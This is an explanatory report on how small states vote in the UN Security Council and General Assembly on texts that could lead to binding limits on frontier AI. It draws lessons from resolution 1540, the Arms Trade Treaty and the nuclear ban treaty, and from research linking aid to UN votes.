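# How small states vote on binding international limits on AI at the UN Security Council and General Assembly

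## How the two bodies vote and what can bind a state

All 193 UN member states can vote on questions of peace and security in the General Assembly, which for the most part can only make recommendations. Fifteen of them sit on the Security Council, which can impose legal duties on every member. As of 5 December 2026, neither body appears to have voted on a binding limit on frontier AI, meaning a legal duty to restrict the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. The evidence on how small states might vote on such a limit therefore consists of their votes on related texts.

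Most of those texts come from the Assembly. On 1 December 2025 it voted on autonomous weapons (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action), on military AI in general and on AI in the command systems of nuclear weapons, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In February 2026 it voted on the members of a scientific panel on AI (AP, 2026). In November 2026 one of its committees voted on a Russian text about AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The firmest wording is in the resolution on nuclear command, where the Assembly "demanded" that humans keep control, but a demand by the Assembly has only the force of a recommendation. In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the Assembly asked a separate treaty forum to finish its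 preparatory work "with a view to future negotiations" but opened no negotiations itself.

The Council has produced less on AI. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* says a statement on AI by four countries there opened the way for discussion of the subject but made no claim about governance. In October 2026, the Council unanimously adopted the nearest thing it has to an AI resolution, a Greek text on digital technology and violence against children in armed conflict. It called on warring parties not to recruit children through social media, gaming platforms and messaging services, and asked states to take protective measures in their national systems. The United States, Russia, China and Somalia all voted for it and then voiced reservations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *مجلس الأمن يصدر قراراً لمواجهة العنف الرقمي ضد الأطفال في النزاعات المسلحة*.

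### Small states and elected members

A small state is a UN member with fewer than about ten million people, the threshold used by the Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore founded in 1992. More than half of the UN's members fall below it. The Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), each of which can veto a resolution, and ten elected members, which serve two-year terms and have no veto. CIVICUS Lens' *UN Security Council* explains that the elections are staggered, so half of the elected seats go to new members each year. The whole General Assembly votes by secret ballot, and a candidate needs two thirds of the votes.

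No permanent member of the Security Council is a small state, so a small state can join only by election, and large states compete for the same ten elected seats. In 2020 Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, with about 110,000 people, served alongside Indonesia, with some 270 million. The UN (2026) reported that Denmark and Pakistan, both elected members, jointly led the negotiations in 2026 on a resolution about attacks on peacekeepers. Of the two, only Denmark is a small state. At any given time the great majority of small states are outside the Council, and their weight in the UN comes from their number in the General Assembly.

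### Nine votes and the veto

Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the UN's *Voting system*, any nine yes votes out of fifteen are enough for the Security Council to decide a procedural matter. All other decisions need nine yes votes "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member counts as concurring unless it votes no, so one that dislikes a draft but does not want to block it can abstain.

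A Security Council resolution can pass even when most of the permanent members abstain. In January 2020 four of the five abstained on a resolution about aid deliveries into Syria, and it passed because France and all ten elected members voted for it. Sievers and Daws (2020) describe the vote in *Voting on resolution 2504 (2020), on Syrian humanitarian access*, an update to their handbook on Council procedure.

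A draft on a matter of substance thus needs at least nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against. Even with all five permanent members in favour, it needs the votes of four of the ten elected members, so seven elected members can block it by abstaining together. Because only yes votes count toward the nine, an elected member's abstention hurts a draft as much as a no vote.

In May 2015, one more abstention would have defeated a Council resolution on small arms. Lithuania, a small state then in its second year as an elected member, had negotiated the text, which passed by nine votes to none. Angola, Chad, Nigeria, Venezuela, China and Russia abstained. All six objected that the text lacked provisions on armed groups outside state control. Chad had proposed such provisions without success, and its representative told the Council, "We are deeply disappointed and shocked". Sievers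 and Daws (2015), in *Resolution passed by minimum number of affirmative votes*, count only four adoptions by the bare minimum since the Council grew to fifteen members in 1966. They infer that members have mostly avoided bringing such weakly supported drafts to a vote. If that is right, the ability of seven members to block a resolution by withholding their votes matters mostly before the meeting, when sponsors count their likely support.

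A permanent member's no vote counts as a veto only if the draft has at least nine yes votes. In December 2014 Jordan put forward a draft calling for an end to the Israeli occupation by 2017. Eight members voted yes, the United States and Australia voted no, and Lithuania, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Korea and the United Kingdom abstained. The American vote was not a veto because the draft lacked a ninth yes vote (Sievers and Daws, 2015, *Draft resolution on Palestine receives only eight affirmative votes*). If any of the five abstainers had voted yes, it would have been a veto. The UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015) applies the same test in its list of vetoes. In July 2020 France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against two Russian drafts on Syria. Each draft got only four yes votes, so these votes were not vetoes either, according to *Two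 Russian drafts on Syria humanitarian crossings are latest in a series* (Sievers and Daws, 2020).

Elected members who abstain can therefore spare a permanent member the embarrassment of a veto, whether or not they mean to. Rwanda, for example, gave a different reason for abstaining in 2014, saying that the fifteen members had had no chance to negotiate the draft. If a future AI draft failed with eight yes votes and one no vote, from the United States or China, it would be recorded as lacking enough votes and would not appear on the list of vetoes.

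### Counting votes in the Assembly

Each member of the Assembly has one vote, and none has a veto. The September edition of its rules of procedure (UN, 2025) requires a majority of the members "present and voting" for ordinary decisions and two thirds of them for important questions. Important questions include recommendations on the maintenance of peace and security, elections to the Council, the admission and expulsion of members, and the budget. The Assembly can add categories by simple majority. Its committees, which vote on most texts before the full Assembly (the plenary) does, decide everything by simple majority. A tied vote leads to a second one within 48 hours, and a second tie defeats the proposal.

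"Present and voting" covers only members that vote yes or no. A state that abstains is not counted when calculating the majority, but it still counts toward the quorum, which for any decision is a majority of the membership (97 states).

The plenary's vote on AI in nuclear command was 118 yes, 9 no and 44 abstentions. Abstentions do not count, so the text needed 64 of the remaining 127 votes for a simple majority, or 85 for two thirds. Its 118 yes votes, or 93 percent, were enough under either rule. They would still have been enough if all 44 abstaining states had voted no, since 118 is 69 percent of 171. Under the two-thirds rule, opponents would have needed 60 no votes to defeat the text.

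| Vote | Result | Votes that count | Simple majority | Two thirds | Non-voting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command, plenary, December 2025 | 118-9-44 | 127 | 64 | 85 | 22 |
| Members of the scientific panel, plenary, February 2026 | 117-2-2 | 119 | 60 | 80 | 72 |
| Russia's text on AI governance, committee, November 2026 | 79-57-47 | 136 | 69 | 91 | 10 |

The choice of rule could matter for the Russian text. Its 79 yes votes were 58 percent of the votes that counted, which is enough in a committee but would fall short of two thirds. EconoTimes reports 47 abstentions and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports 42, but the difference does not affect the outcome. The plenary is due to take up the text in December 2026.

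In the Security Council, an abstention withholds one of the nine yes votes that a draft needs. In the General Assembly, an abstention makes adoption easier than a no vote would, because it lowers the number of yes votes required. But most Assembly resolutions are not binding, so how many states vote yes, and which ones, often matters more than whether the text passes. An abstention there still weakens the result for the sponsors, who wanted that state's support on record.

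### Abstaining and not voting

The last column of the table counts non-voting states, those with no recorded choice. The resolution on nuclear command and the vote on the scientific panel got almost the same number of yes votes. But 44 states abstained on the first and 22 did not vote, while only Tunisia and Ukraine abstained on the second and 72 states did not vote. Counting non-voting states as abstentions would make the panel look like the more contested text, which seems wrong because only two states voted against it.

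An abstention is recorded under a state's name, and the state often explains it. Ukraine told the Assembly that it abstained because it objected to a Russian expert on the panel. The tally does not record why 72 states did not vote, or which of them were absent and which were present but did not vote. Sievers and Daws (2024), in *Algeria's non-participation in 2024 Western Sahara vote is first such case*, write that states regularly stay out of Assembly votes in this way, but that it is very rare in the Council. When Algeria declined to take part in a Council vote in October 2024, it was the first member to do so since 2001. Sievers and Daws think that not participating draws more attention than an abstention and possibly more than a no vote. Like an abstention, it does not count toward the nine votes needed to adopt a resolution.

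Some non-voting in the Assembly probably has little to do with policy, because a small mission with a few diplomats cannot cover every meeting. The results of autumn 2025 are consistent with this. The committee vote on autonomous weapons was 156-5-8, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the plenary vote a few weeks later was 164-6-7. The number of non-voting states fell from 24 to 16, and nearly all of the newcomers voted yes. On AI in nuclear command, the committee vote was 115-8-44, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, and the plenary vote was 118-9-44, with the same number of abstentions. Totals can hide offsetting changes by individual states, but on these two texts the abstentions look deliberate and a good part of the non-voting looks accidental.

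A state can also lose its Assembly vote under Article 19 of the Charter if its unpaid dues equal or exceed its contributions for the past two full years, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. The sums need not be large. In a 2025 letter, the UN Secretary-General put the minimum payment at $785,900 for São Tomé and Príncipe, a country of fewer than 250,000 people, and at $115.7 million for Venezuela. According to the UN, the Assembly let São Tomé and Príncipe and Bolivia vote until the end of its eightieth session but refused Afghanistan the same exemption for the second year running. Nine states had no vote at the beginning of February 2026, according to Report's *Venezuela, eight other countries lose voting rights at UN General Assembly* (2026). Unpaid dues can therefore explain only a small part of the 72 states that did not vote later that month.

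### What a state can do besides voting

The Assembly often adopts texts by consensus, which means that no state asks for a vote. It created the AI panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance this way in August 2025. The UN reported that Iraq, for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, and Denmark, for the European Union, then put their views on record. Consensus leaves no record of which states supported a text and which merely didn't object. Any single delegation can prevent it by requesting a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's choice. Such requests are now routine in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. In 2025 it put 49 of its 63 texts to recorded votes, and delegations requested 160 votes in all on whole texts or parts of them.

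Any state may ask the Assembly or a committee for a paragraph vote, which is a separate vote on one passage before the vote on the whole text. This lets a delegation oppose a passage and still support the resolution. If another state objects to the request, the members first vote on whether to split the text. In November 2025, the First Committee voted 112-49-6 to keep a disputed paragraph in a Russian text about weapons in outer space, then adopted the whole text by 119-49-7, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 24th plenary meeting* (2025).

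States give their reasons in explanations of vote, short statements made before or after the voting. In the space debate, two small states, Switzerland and New Zealand, did not support the Russian text. Switzerland abstained. Its delegate called a legally binding instrument on space weapons an important goal but objected to the wording of several paragraphs. New Zealand voted no because its government did not consider a treaty against placing weapons in space a workable answer and preferred a mix of voluntary and binding measures. Switzerland's statement places it closer to the sponsors than to New Zealand on the question of binding law, which the vote tally alone does not show.

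States can publicly back a text before the vote by co-sponsoring it. Delegations can add their names until the last moment, when the committee's secretary asks whether anyone else wishes to join. However, a sponsor may not explain its vote on its own proposal, as the chair reminded delegations in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). A government with reservations may therefore prefer to vote yes without co-sponsoring, so that it can explain its vote. States outside the Security Council can also co-sponsor Council drafts, though they cannot vote on them. Supporters of the 2015 small-arms resolution gathered 56 co-sponsors, most of them European, partly to make up for the narrow vote in the Council.

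Vote tallies also include mistakes. A delegation that presses the wrong button is not allowed to interrupt the vote, but it can tell the secretariat afterwards how it meant to vote, and the secretariat notes this in the official record.

### Three routes to a binding rule

A yes vote in the Assembly does not by itself oblige a state to do anything, except on internal UN matters such as the budget. A binding limit on AI would have to come from a Council decision or a treaty, and a treaty can start with an Assembly vote or in a forum that works by consensus.

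The Security Council is the quickest route to binding states. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions, and Chapter VII lets the Council impose measures once it has found a threat to the peace. It used these powers in 2004, when resolution 1540 ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. Much of what the Council adopts is weaker. The October 2026 text on children, for example, mostly calls on states and invites them to act. A small state outside the Council would have no vote on a binding AI decision and no right to opt out, and it would have to pass the laws, find the inspectors and write the reports. If it were on the Council, it could supply one of the nine votes needed. Any of the five permanent members could veto the decision, and two of them, the United States and China, are home to most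 of the companies that a limit on frontier AI would restrict.

The Assembly can avoid the veto by voting to open treaty negotiations, as it did for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Small states count for most here because they hold more than half the votes. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and voting for one is much easier than joining. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted its yearly resolution supporting the nuclear ban with 119 votes in favour, 45 against and 12 abstentions, but only 74 states were parties to the treaty, none of them nuclear-armed. A small state that follows the process through has to staff a negotiating conference, sign and ratify the treaty, and change its own law. It can also vote to open negotiations and do none of this. Abstaining from that vote doesn't free it from any obligation, because it has none until it joins the treaty.

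The remaining route for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty forum of 128 states that meets in Geneva and decides by consensus. Its expert group has had a mandate to draft, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security* quotes it, which left open whether the result should be binding. A state that breaks consensus in the General Assembly only causes a vote, which it may lose, but in the CCW it stops the text. This formally gives the smallest party as much power as the United States, but in practice it has favoured the states that are content with no rule. In November 2026, opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to a diluted agreement that still did not settle the question of binding force, according to CNA's *Nations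 at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

To take part in CCW decisions, a small state must be a party to the convention, which more than sixty UN members are not. Its main burden is then keeping someone in Geneva who can follow technical talks for years. Any protocol would bind only the states that accept it. Because the CCW decides by consensus, a delegation cannot abstain, and if it says nothing when the chair asks for objections, it counts as agreeing.

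## Earlier binding rules and how small states voted on them

Both bodies have produced binding rules on weapons since 2000, and three of these show how small states behave when a vote can lead to legal duties. In 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, a binding order on weapons of mass destruction and non-state groups. In 2013 the General Assembly adopted a treaty on the arms trade after three states had blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus. In 2017 a conference convened by the Assembly, which no nuclear-armed state attended, adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons.

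| Text | Vote | Permanent members | States it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 1540, Security Council, 28 April 2004 | 15-0-0 | All five voted yes | All UN members |
| Arms Trade Treaty, plenary, 2 April 2013 | 154-3-23 | France, the UK and the US voted yes; China and Russia abstained | States that join |
| Nuclear ban treaty, UN conference, 7 July 2017 | 122-1-1 | None took part | States that join (75 by December 2026) |

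### Resolution 1540: the Council makes law for everyone

In 2003 US President George W. Bush told the Assembly that the United States would seek a Council resolution on the spread of weapons of mass destruction to non-state groups. An American draft then circulated among the five permanent members for months before the elected members saw it, according to *Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Germany, an elected member that held the Council presidency in April 2004, said the sponsors had worked on the text among themselves for six months. It welcomed the progress made in the previous four weeks, after other states had seen the draft.

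The resolution forbids states to support non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and requires them to pass and enforce laws against such groups. States must also account for and guard related materials, police their borders, and regulate exports and transit, with penalties for violations. The full text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Decides All States Shall Act to Prevent Proliferation* (2004), sets no end date for these duties. Council sanctions usually concern one country or conflict, but this resolution required all 191 UN members at the time to legislate on a general subject. The United Nations reported that Germany's ambassador called the draft the first major step towards the Council legislating for the rest of the membership.

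Six states outside the Council, three of them small (New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland), asked for a public debate before the vote. The debate took place on 22 April 2004. More than a third of all UN members spoke, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The first speaker, from the Philippines, observed that a country with no such weapons to proliferate would have the same obligations as the countries that made them. Nearly every small state was in that position. "Those who are bound should be heard", the delegate added, in the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004).

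The main objection was to the Council's authority. In the same UN Security Council record, Algeria, an elected member, said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate for the international community, though it accepted an exception because the threat was urgent. Pakistan, an elected member with nuclear weapons, argued that a body in which five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes should not oversee non-proliferation. Indonesia, which was not on the Council, said states could take on legal obligations only voluntarily. Cuba feared that some powers would use the text to justify intercepting ships and aircraft. The statements by Pakistan, Indonesia and Cuba are in the United Nations summary of the debate.

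Several small states had similar doubts about the procedure but wanted the resolution anyway. Switzerland said that rules of this kind belonged in treaties and that the Council could make them only in exceptional and urgent cases. It wanted the Council to treat the measures as provisional and review them later. New Zealand warned against any impression that a few states were drafting laws behind closed doors for everyone else. It also saw an advantage over a treaty, because the resolution would restrain states that had deliberately stayed out of the disarmament treaties. Singapore agreed that a treaty would be ideal but said that negotiating one could take years. Its delegate said that "time is not on our side" and that one attack of the kind the resolution was meant to prevent could mean the physical end of a small state.

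The objectors got some changes. At China's request, the sponsors deleted a reference to interdiction, the stopping of suspect shipments. They also added language on disarmament to the preamble and made clear that the resolution would not force treaties on states that had not joined them. After some speakers warned that six months was too short a term for the committee that would monitor compliance, the sponsors allowed up to two years, as Chile and Germany had proposed. Brazil had asked the sponsors to respect the independence of national parliaments, and the adopted version has states pass the required laws "in accordance with their national procedures". But the final text kept the duty to legislate, and its reference to Chapter VII still covered the whole resolution, although Brazil and Algeria had wanted to drop the reference or limit it to three paragraphs.

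All fifteen members voted yes. Among the elected members, Algeria, Brazil and Pakistan had voiced the strongest doubts, but stopping the text would have taken seven abstentions, and three other elected members (the Philippines, Romania and Spain) were co-sponsors. Benin, which then had fewer than ten million people, was the only small state on the Council that year. It spoke in favour of filling the legal gap but wanted the treaty organisations to negotiate their own protocols as soon as possible. After the vote, Pakistan repeated that the Council could not legislate for the world and said it would accept no inspections of its nuclear sites. If the United States and China ever agreed on a limit for frontier AI, small states might likewise be shown a nearly finished text with a few weeks left for amendments.

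Evidence on how well small states have complied is limited. In the 2004 debate, one delegation warned that many states would need technical, material or logistical support, according to the UN Security Council record. The resolution recognises that some states may lack the laws, experience or money to comply, but it only invites others to help on request, while compliance is compulsory. In April 2006 the Council extended the committee for two more years and called for greater efforts towards full implementation, Reaching Critical Will notes, which suggests that many states had not yet fully implemented the resolution. This evidence does not separate small states from large ones, but the required controls are the same for a country with a few dozen civil servants in the relevant ministries as for one with thousands.

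### The Arms Trade Treaty: around three objections by a vote

The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons, from tanks and warships to small arms. A state party may not authorise a transfer if it knows the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Before authorising any other export, it must assess the risk of serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

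A first negotiating conference failed in July 2012. The second ended on 28 March 2013, when its Australian president ruled that there was no consensus because Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. Five days later Costa Rica, a small state, introduced the text in the Assembly on behalf of a group that included Kenya, Japan and the United Kingdom. The Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions and 13 members absent, according to the United Nations' *Overwhelming Majority of States in General Assembly Say 'Yes'*. Iran, North Korea and Syria cast the three votes against it.

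Some recorded votes differed from what the states intended. According to the UN's disarmament office, Angola and Cape Verde told the secretariat afterwards that they had meant to vote yes (UNODA, 2013). Angola had been recorded as abstaining and Cape Verde as absent, so with their votes corrected the result would have been 156 in favour, 3 against and 22 abstaining. Venezuela's delegate told the Assembly that the country wished to abstain, but the official list records it as absent.

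Nine of the 23 abstaining states were small: Bahrain, Belarus, Fiji, Kuwait, Laos, Nicaragua, Oman, Qatar and Swaziland. Only Belarus and Nicaragua explained their votes. Both objected that the treaty did not ban arms transfers to non-state groups, and Nicaragua recalled that it had lost tens of thousands of lives in the 1980s to such groups, armed from abroad. Lebanon, speaking for the Arab states, criticised the treaty for favouring exporters and for leaving out the rights of peoples under occupation. These criticisms probably partly explain why Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and Qatar abstained, though Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates shared them and voted yes.

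The larger abstainers gave two kinds of reason. Bolivia, Cuba, Ecuador and Indonesia, which buy more weapons than they sell, complained that the text favoured exporting states over importing ones. Cuba added that exporters would judge importers by subjective criteria. China and Egypt objected mainly to how the treaty was adopted. Egypt called the adoption of a disarmament instrument by recorded vote "a dangerous precedent", and China said that a treaty without consensus would never be universal. Singapore voted yes but regretted that certain articles had appeared late on the last day of the conference, with little time for debate. The United States also voted yes but said the consensus rule remained important to it.

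Small states also influenced the treaty's content. Iceland thanked about a hundred delegations for backing a clause that makes exporters consider the risk of gender-based violence. Trinidad and Tobago, speaking for the Caribbean Community, welcomed the treaty but was disappointed that the articles on scope and diversion left out ammunition and parts. The Caribbean states accepted a weaker text than they wanted so that large exporters could support it.

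That exchange makes the Arms Trade Treaty a poor example of a treaty adopted over the great powers' opposition. Three permanent members voted for it, and the two that abstained did not try to stop it. Russia told the Assembly that it was ready "not to object". Moving from a blocked conference to an Assembly vote therefore worked in 2013 against three isolated opponents. Some states proposed the same move for autonomous weapons in 2026. The 2013 votes also did not reliably predict which states would join the treaty. China abstained but became a party in 2020, while the United States, a co-sponsor, signed the treaty but never ratified it.

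### The nuclear ban: a treaty without the nuclear powers

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons began with a vote that the nuclear-armed states lost. On 27 October 2016, the General Assembly's First Committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to convene negotiations in 2017, according to NL Times' *Netherlands didn't vote on UN talks over international nuclear weapons ban* (2016). The plenary approved the decision in December by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The drop of ten yes votes is weak evidence of declining support, because no votes and abstentions also fell and the number of non-voting states doubled from 16 to 32.

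The United States had asked its NATO allies to vote no on the 2016 UN nuclear weapons resolution. The Netherlands was the only ally to abstain, after its parliament had called for a yes, according to DutchNews.nl's *The Netherlands abstains in UN nuclear weapons vote* (2016). With some seventeen million people it is not a small state, but it faced the same choice as small allies of a great power. According to its *Stemverklaring van Nederland bij de Verenigde Naties* (2016), it supported a binding ban in principle, provided that the ban was comprehensive and verifiable and did not weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the main treaty on nuclear weapons.

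The negotiations opened in March 2017 under Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat. The draft banned developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and barred members from letting other states station them on their territory. On 7 July the Netherlands formally objected and asked for a recorded vote. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority and received 122 votes in favour, with the Netherlands against and Singapore abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*.

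The Netherlands gave three reasons for voting no. It said the ban was incompatible with its duties as a NATO member, compliance could not be verified, and its review meetings would compete with those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. NATO membership was its main concern. Dutch diplomats had negotiated in good faith and proposed a clause on timing to reconcile the ban with that membership, but most delegations rejected the clause.

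### Singapore's abstention

Singapore voted to open the negotiations but abstained on the resulting treaty because the conference had rejected its proposals on how the treaty would relate to older ones, including the one that makes South-East Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. It wanted a clear statement that states' rights under other agreements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, would not change. It also thought the conference should have taken more time over conflicting positions.

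Singapore didn't explain its concern about the law of the sea. Several delegations, including Argentina, Ecuador and Iran, had wanted to ban the transit of nuclear weapons, and Peru said it interpreted the adopted text as banning it. Singapore may have had this in mind, because a dispute over which ships may pass would be costly for a port on one of the world's busiest straits.

A few months later, in *Singapore's Explanation of Vote for the Nuclear Weapons Cluster*, Khoo (2017) gave the First Committee the further, more general reason that meaningful progress on disarmament would be possible only when all relevant parties joined in. But Khoo also acknowledged that the treaty reflected the will of a majority and called for finding it a realistic, complementary role.

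Singapore's position has hardly changed since. It still abstained on the Assembly's yearly resolution about the treaty in 2025, and it is the only member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations that has not signed, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Singapore*. The Monitor, which tracks the treaty and favours it, judges Singapore's policies compatible with every prohibition, so joining would require no change in conduct. Singapore has attended all three regular meetings of the parties as an observer. In November 2025 it voted for a broader disarmament resolution but restated its concerns about the ban, according to *Singapore's Explanation of Vote after the Vote on A/C.1/80/L.55* (2025), from its Permanent Mission to the UN. Singapore thus abstains because of the treaty's legal drafting and the absence of the nuclear powers, and it has kept open the option of joining for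 nine years.

Other states with similar doubts voted yes. Switzerland said some provisions were not verifiable enough or put existing treaties at risk. Sweden had a long list of objections but supported adoption because "anything else would be to evade an obligation". The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, told the conference that its yes vote was not a promise to sign, given its alliance with Washington. None of the three has joined the treaty, so their legal position today is the same as Singapore's, and they differ from it in the vote they were willing to put on record.

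### What a treaty achieves without the great powers

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) entered into force in January 2021. By the end of its first review conference, in December 2026, it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, and 46 more countries had attended as observers, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an AP report carried by WPXI. Many of the parties are small states. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026), 12 of the 16 states in Oceania are parties. In Europe, where NATO is strong, only five are: Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Malta and San Marino. The Monitor also counts 33 "umbrella" states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, 29 of them European. Whether a small state has joined seems to depend more on its alliances than on its size.

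Small states can help make a treaty that every great power opposes, but they cannot make it bind those powers. Several nuclear-armed states vowed in July 2017 never to support or sign the nuclear ban treaty, as Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Weapon States React U.N. Nuke Ban Treaty* reported, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the 2026 conference. The Netherlands (2022) attended the first meeting of the parties as an observer and rejected the claim that the treaty's provisions had any binding effect on it.

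Supporters reply that a ban can change behaviour without binding everyone. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* presents the argument that the treaty closes a legal gap, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not expressly outlaw nuclear weapons, and makes these weapons less central to security policy. APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy figures, described the ban in 2017 as a legal duty for those who sign and a moral norm for everyone. The Monitor makes the more political argument that each state that joins the treaty, or merely stops opposing it, adds to the pressure on those that keep the weapons, and that a state that joins gives up the option of relying on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

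There is some evidence for this. Parties and signatories together now make up more than half of the world's states, and small states are still joining. Kyrgyzstan announced its decision to join in April 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). At the 2026 conference, the parties agreed on a UN-managed programme to help people harmed by nuclear tests but put off creating a trust fund. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the conference had already affected nuclear powers, citing a British inquiry into the treatment of nuclear test veterans and a wider French compensation law, both from the days around the meeting. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish that the treaty caused either step, and both steps concern victims of old tests rather than limits on weapons.

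According to the Monitor, the ban has fewer parties than the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons had at the same age, but since the pandemic it has grown at a similar pace to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the biological weapons convention. This is reasonable evidence that the treaty has not stalled, but weaker evidence that it has influence. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start, and the number of parties to the ban matters less because none of them has nuclear weapons.

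Nine years after the ban treaty's adoption, however, it is hard to name a weapon that any nuclear-armed state gave up because of it. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly expects the global stockpile to grow, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. The Monitor itself reports that nuclear-armed states are modernising and expanding their forces and that many umbrella states are taking on more direct nuclear roles. It attributes this mainly to geopolitics, including the war in Ukraine. The build-up might have been faster without the ban, but no one can observe that.

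Critics trace this outcome to the way the treaty came about. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in its *Press Statement on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* that treaties fail to achieve their objectives when they ignore the interests of some stakeholders. Pakistan is not neutral, since it would have had to disarm under the treaty. The consensus method it prefers has also failed. In the 2004 debate, Chile complained that states had used the need for consensus to obstruct a treaty on fissile material, the explosive core of nuclear weapons. In practice, a small state may have to choose between a treaty without the great powers and no treaty.

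A frontier AI treaty that the United States and China refused to join would have the same weakness as the nuclear ban. It could still apply on its members' own territory, where it might regulate data centres and which models may operate, much as parties to the nuclear ban may not host another state's weapons. Those rules would put pressure on developers only if the members together offered sites, electricity or customers that developers could not easily replace.

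## Pressure on small states and how abstention is received

Governments sometimes reward or punish each other for votes at the UN. Most research on this concerns the United States, because it has long been a large donor and because its State Department has reported to Congress since 1984 on how other countries vote. The studies offer good evidence of a link between money and votes in the Security Council, and weaker evidence of one in the General Assembly. They cover only countries that can receive aid, so they leave out rich small states such as Denmark and Switzerland.

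### Aid to elected members of the Security Council

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid that developing countries received while serving on the Council with the aid they received at other times. When a country joined, its combined economic and military aid from the US rose by 59 percent on average, in data from 1946 to 2001, and its development aid from the UN rose by 8 percent.

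"How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?" considers three explanations for the extra aid that elected members receive. Members may sell their votes, a seat may draw attention to a country's needs, or a country that becomes more active abroad may win both a seat and more aid. The timing supports the first explanation. Aid jumped in the year of election, stayed high for the two-year term and then fell back almost at once, a pattern that is hard to explain by the other two. Aid also rose more in years when a major crisis made Council votes valuable, and it is largely chance which countries hold a seat in those years. The increase in UN aid came mainly from UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has had great influence.

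It is less obvious why anyone would pay for these votes, since one index of formal voting power gives each elected member less than 0.2 percent of the power in the Council and each permanent member 19.6 percent. But a sponsor may want more than the nine votes it needs. *Bilateral or Multilateral?* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2021) cites research finding that American public support for using force is 6 to 10 percentage points higher when the Council is unanimous, so a vote has some value to the US government even when it doesn't change the Council's decision.

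Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2006) looked for the same pattern at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the United States has the largest share of votes. Their published article, *Global horse trading*, covers 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Elected Council members were more likely to take part in IMF programmes, and there was some evidence that the IMF attached fewer conditions to their loans. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland also found that a Council seat raises World Bank lending, as Carter and Stone (2014) note in *Democracy and Multilateralism*.

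All of this work compared members with non-members without looking at how the members voted. Dreher and colleagues examined the votes, using a record of 36,550 votes on 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. They separated members that always voted with the United States in a given year from members that differed at least once. The first group received about 42 percent more US aid than when they were off the Council, and about 51 percent more in loans from both the IMF and the World Bank. The second group received no significant increase in aid or loans. The difference between the groups was statistically significant for US aid and IMF loans but not for World Bank loans.

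The pattern held when they controlled for how often each country votes with the United States in the Assembly, so the money did not simply go to countries that already tended to vote with it. They concede that some unmeasured factor could still influence both votes and money. US aid to Jordan, for example, more than doubled in 2014, when Jordan joined the Council, but Jordan was also taking in refugees from the Syrian war.

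The form of aid seems to depend on a government's relationship with the United States. Allies got direct aid, while less friendly governments got IMF and World Bank loans, where American voters are less likely to notice their government's role. *U.S. Power Politics and the United Nations*, a case study of the break-up of Yugoslavia, is consistent with this pattern. It found no evidence of vote buying through direct aid but some signs of it through multilateral aid.

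### Aid and votes in the General Assembly

The United States has little need to buy votes to win in the Assembly, because the resolutions it cares about nearly always pass. Carter and Stone argue that it buys votes to look less isolated. They compared votes that the State Department had marked as important with aid paid between 1985 and 2001.
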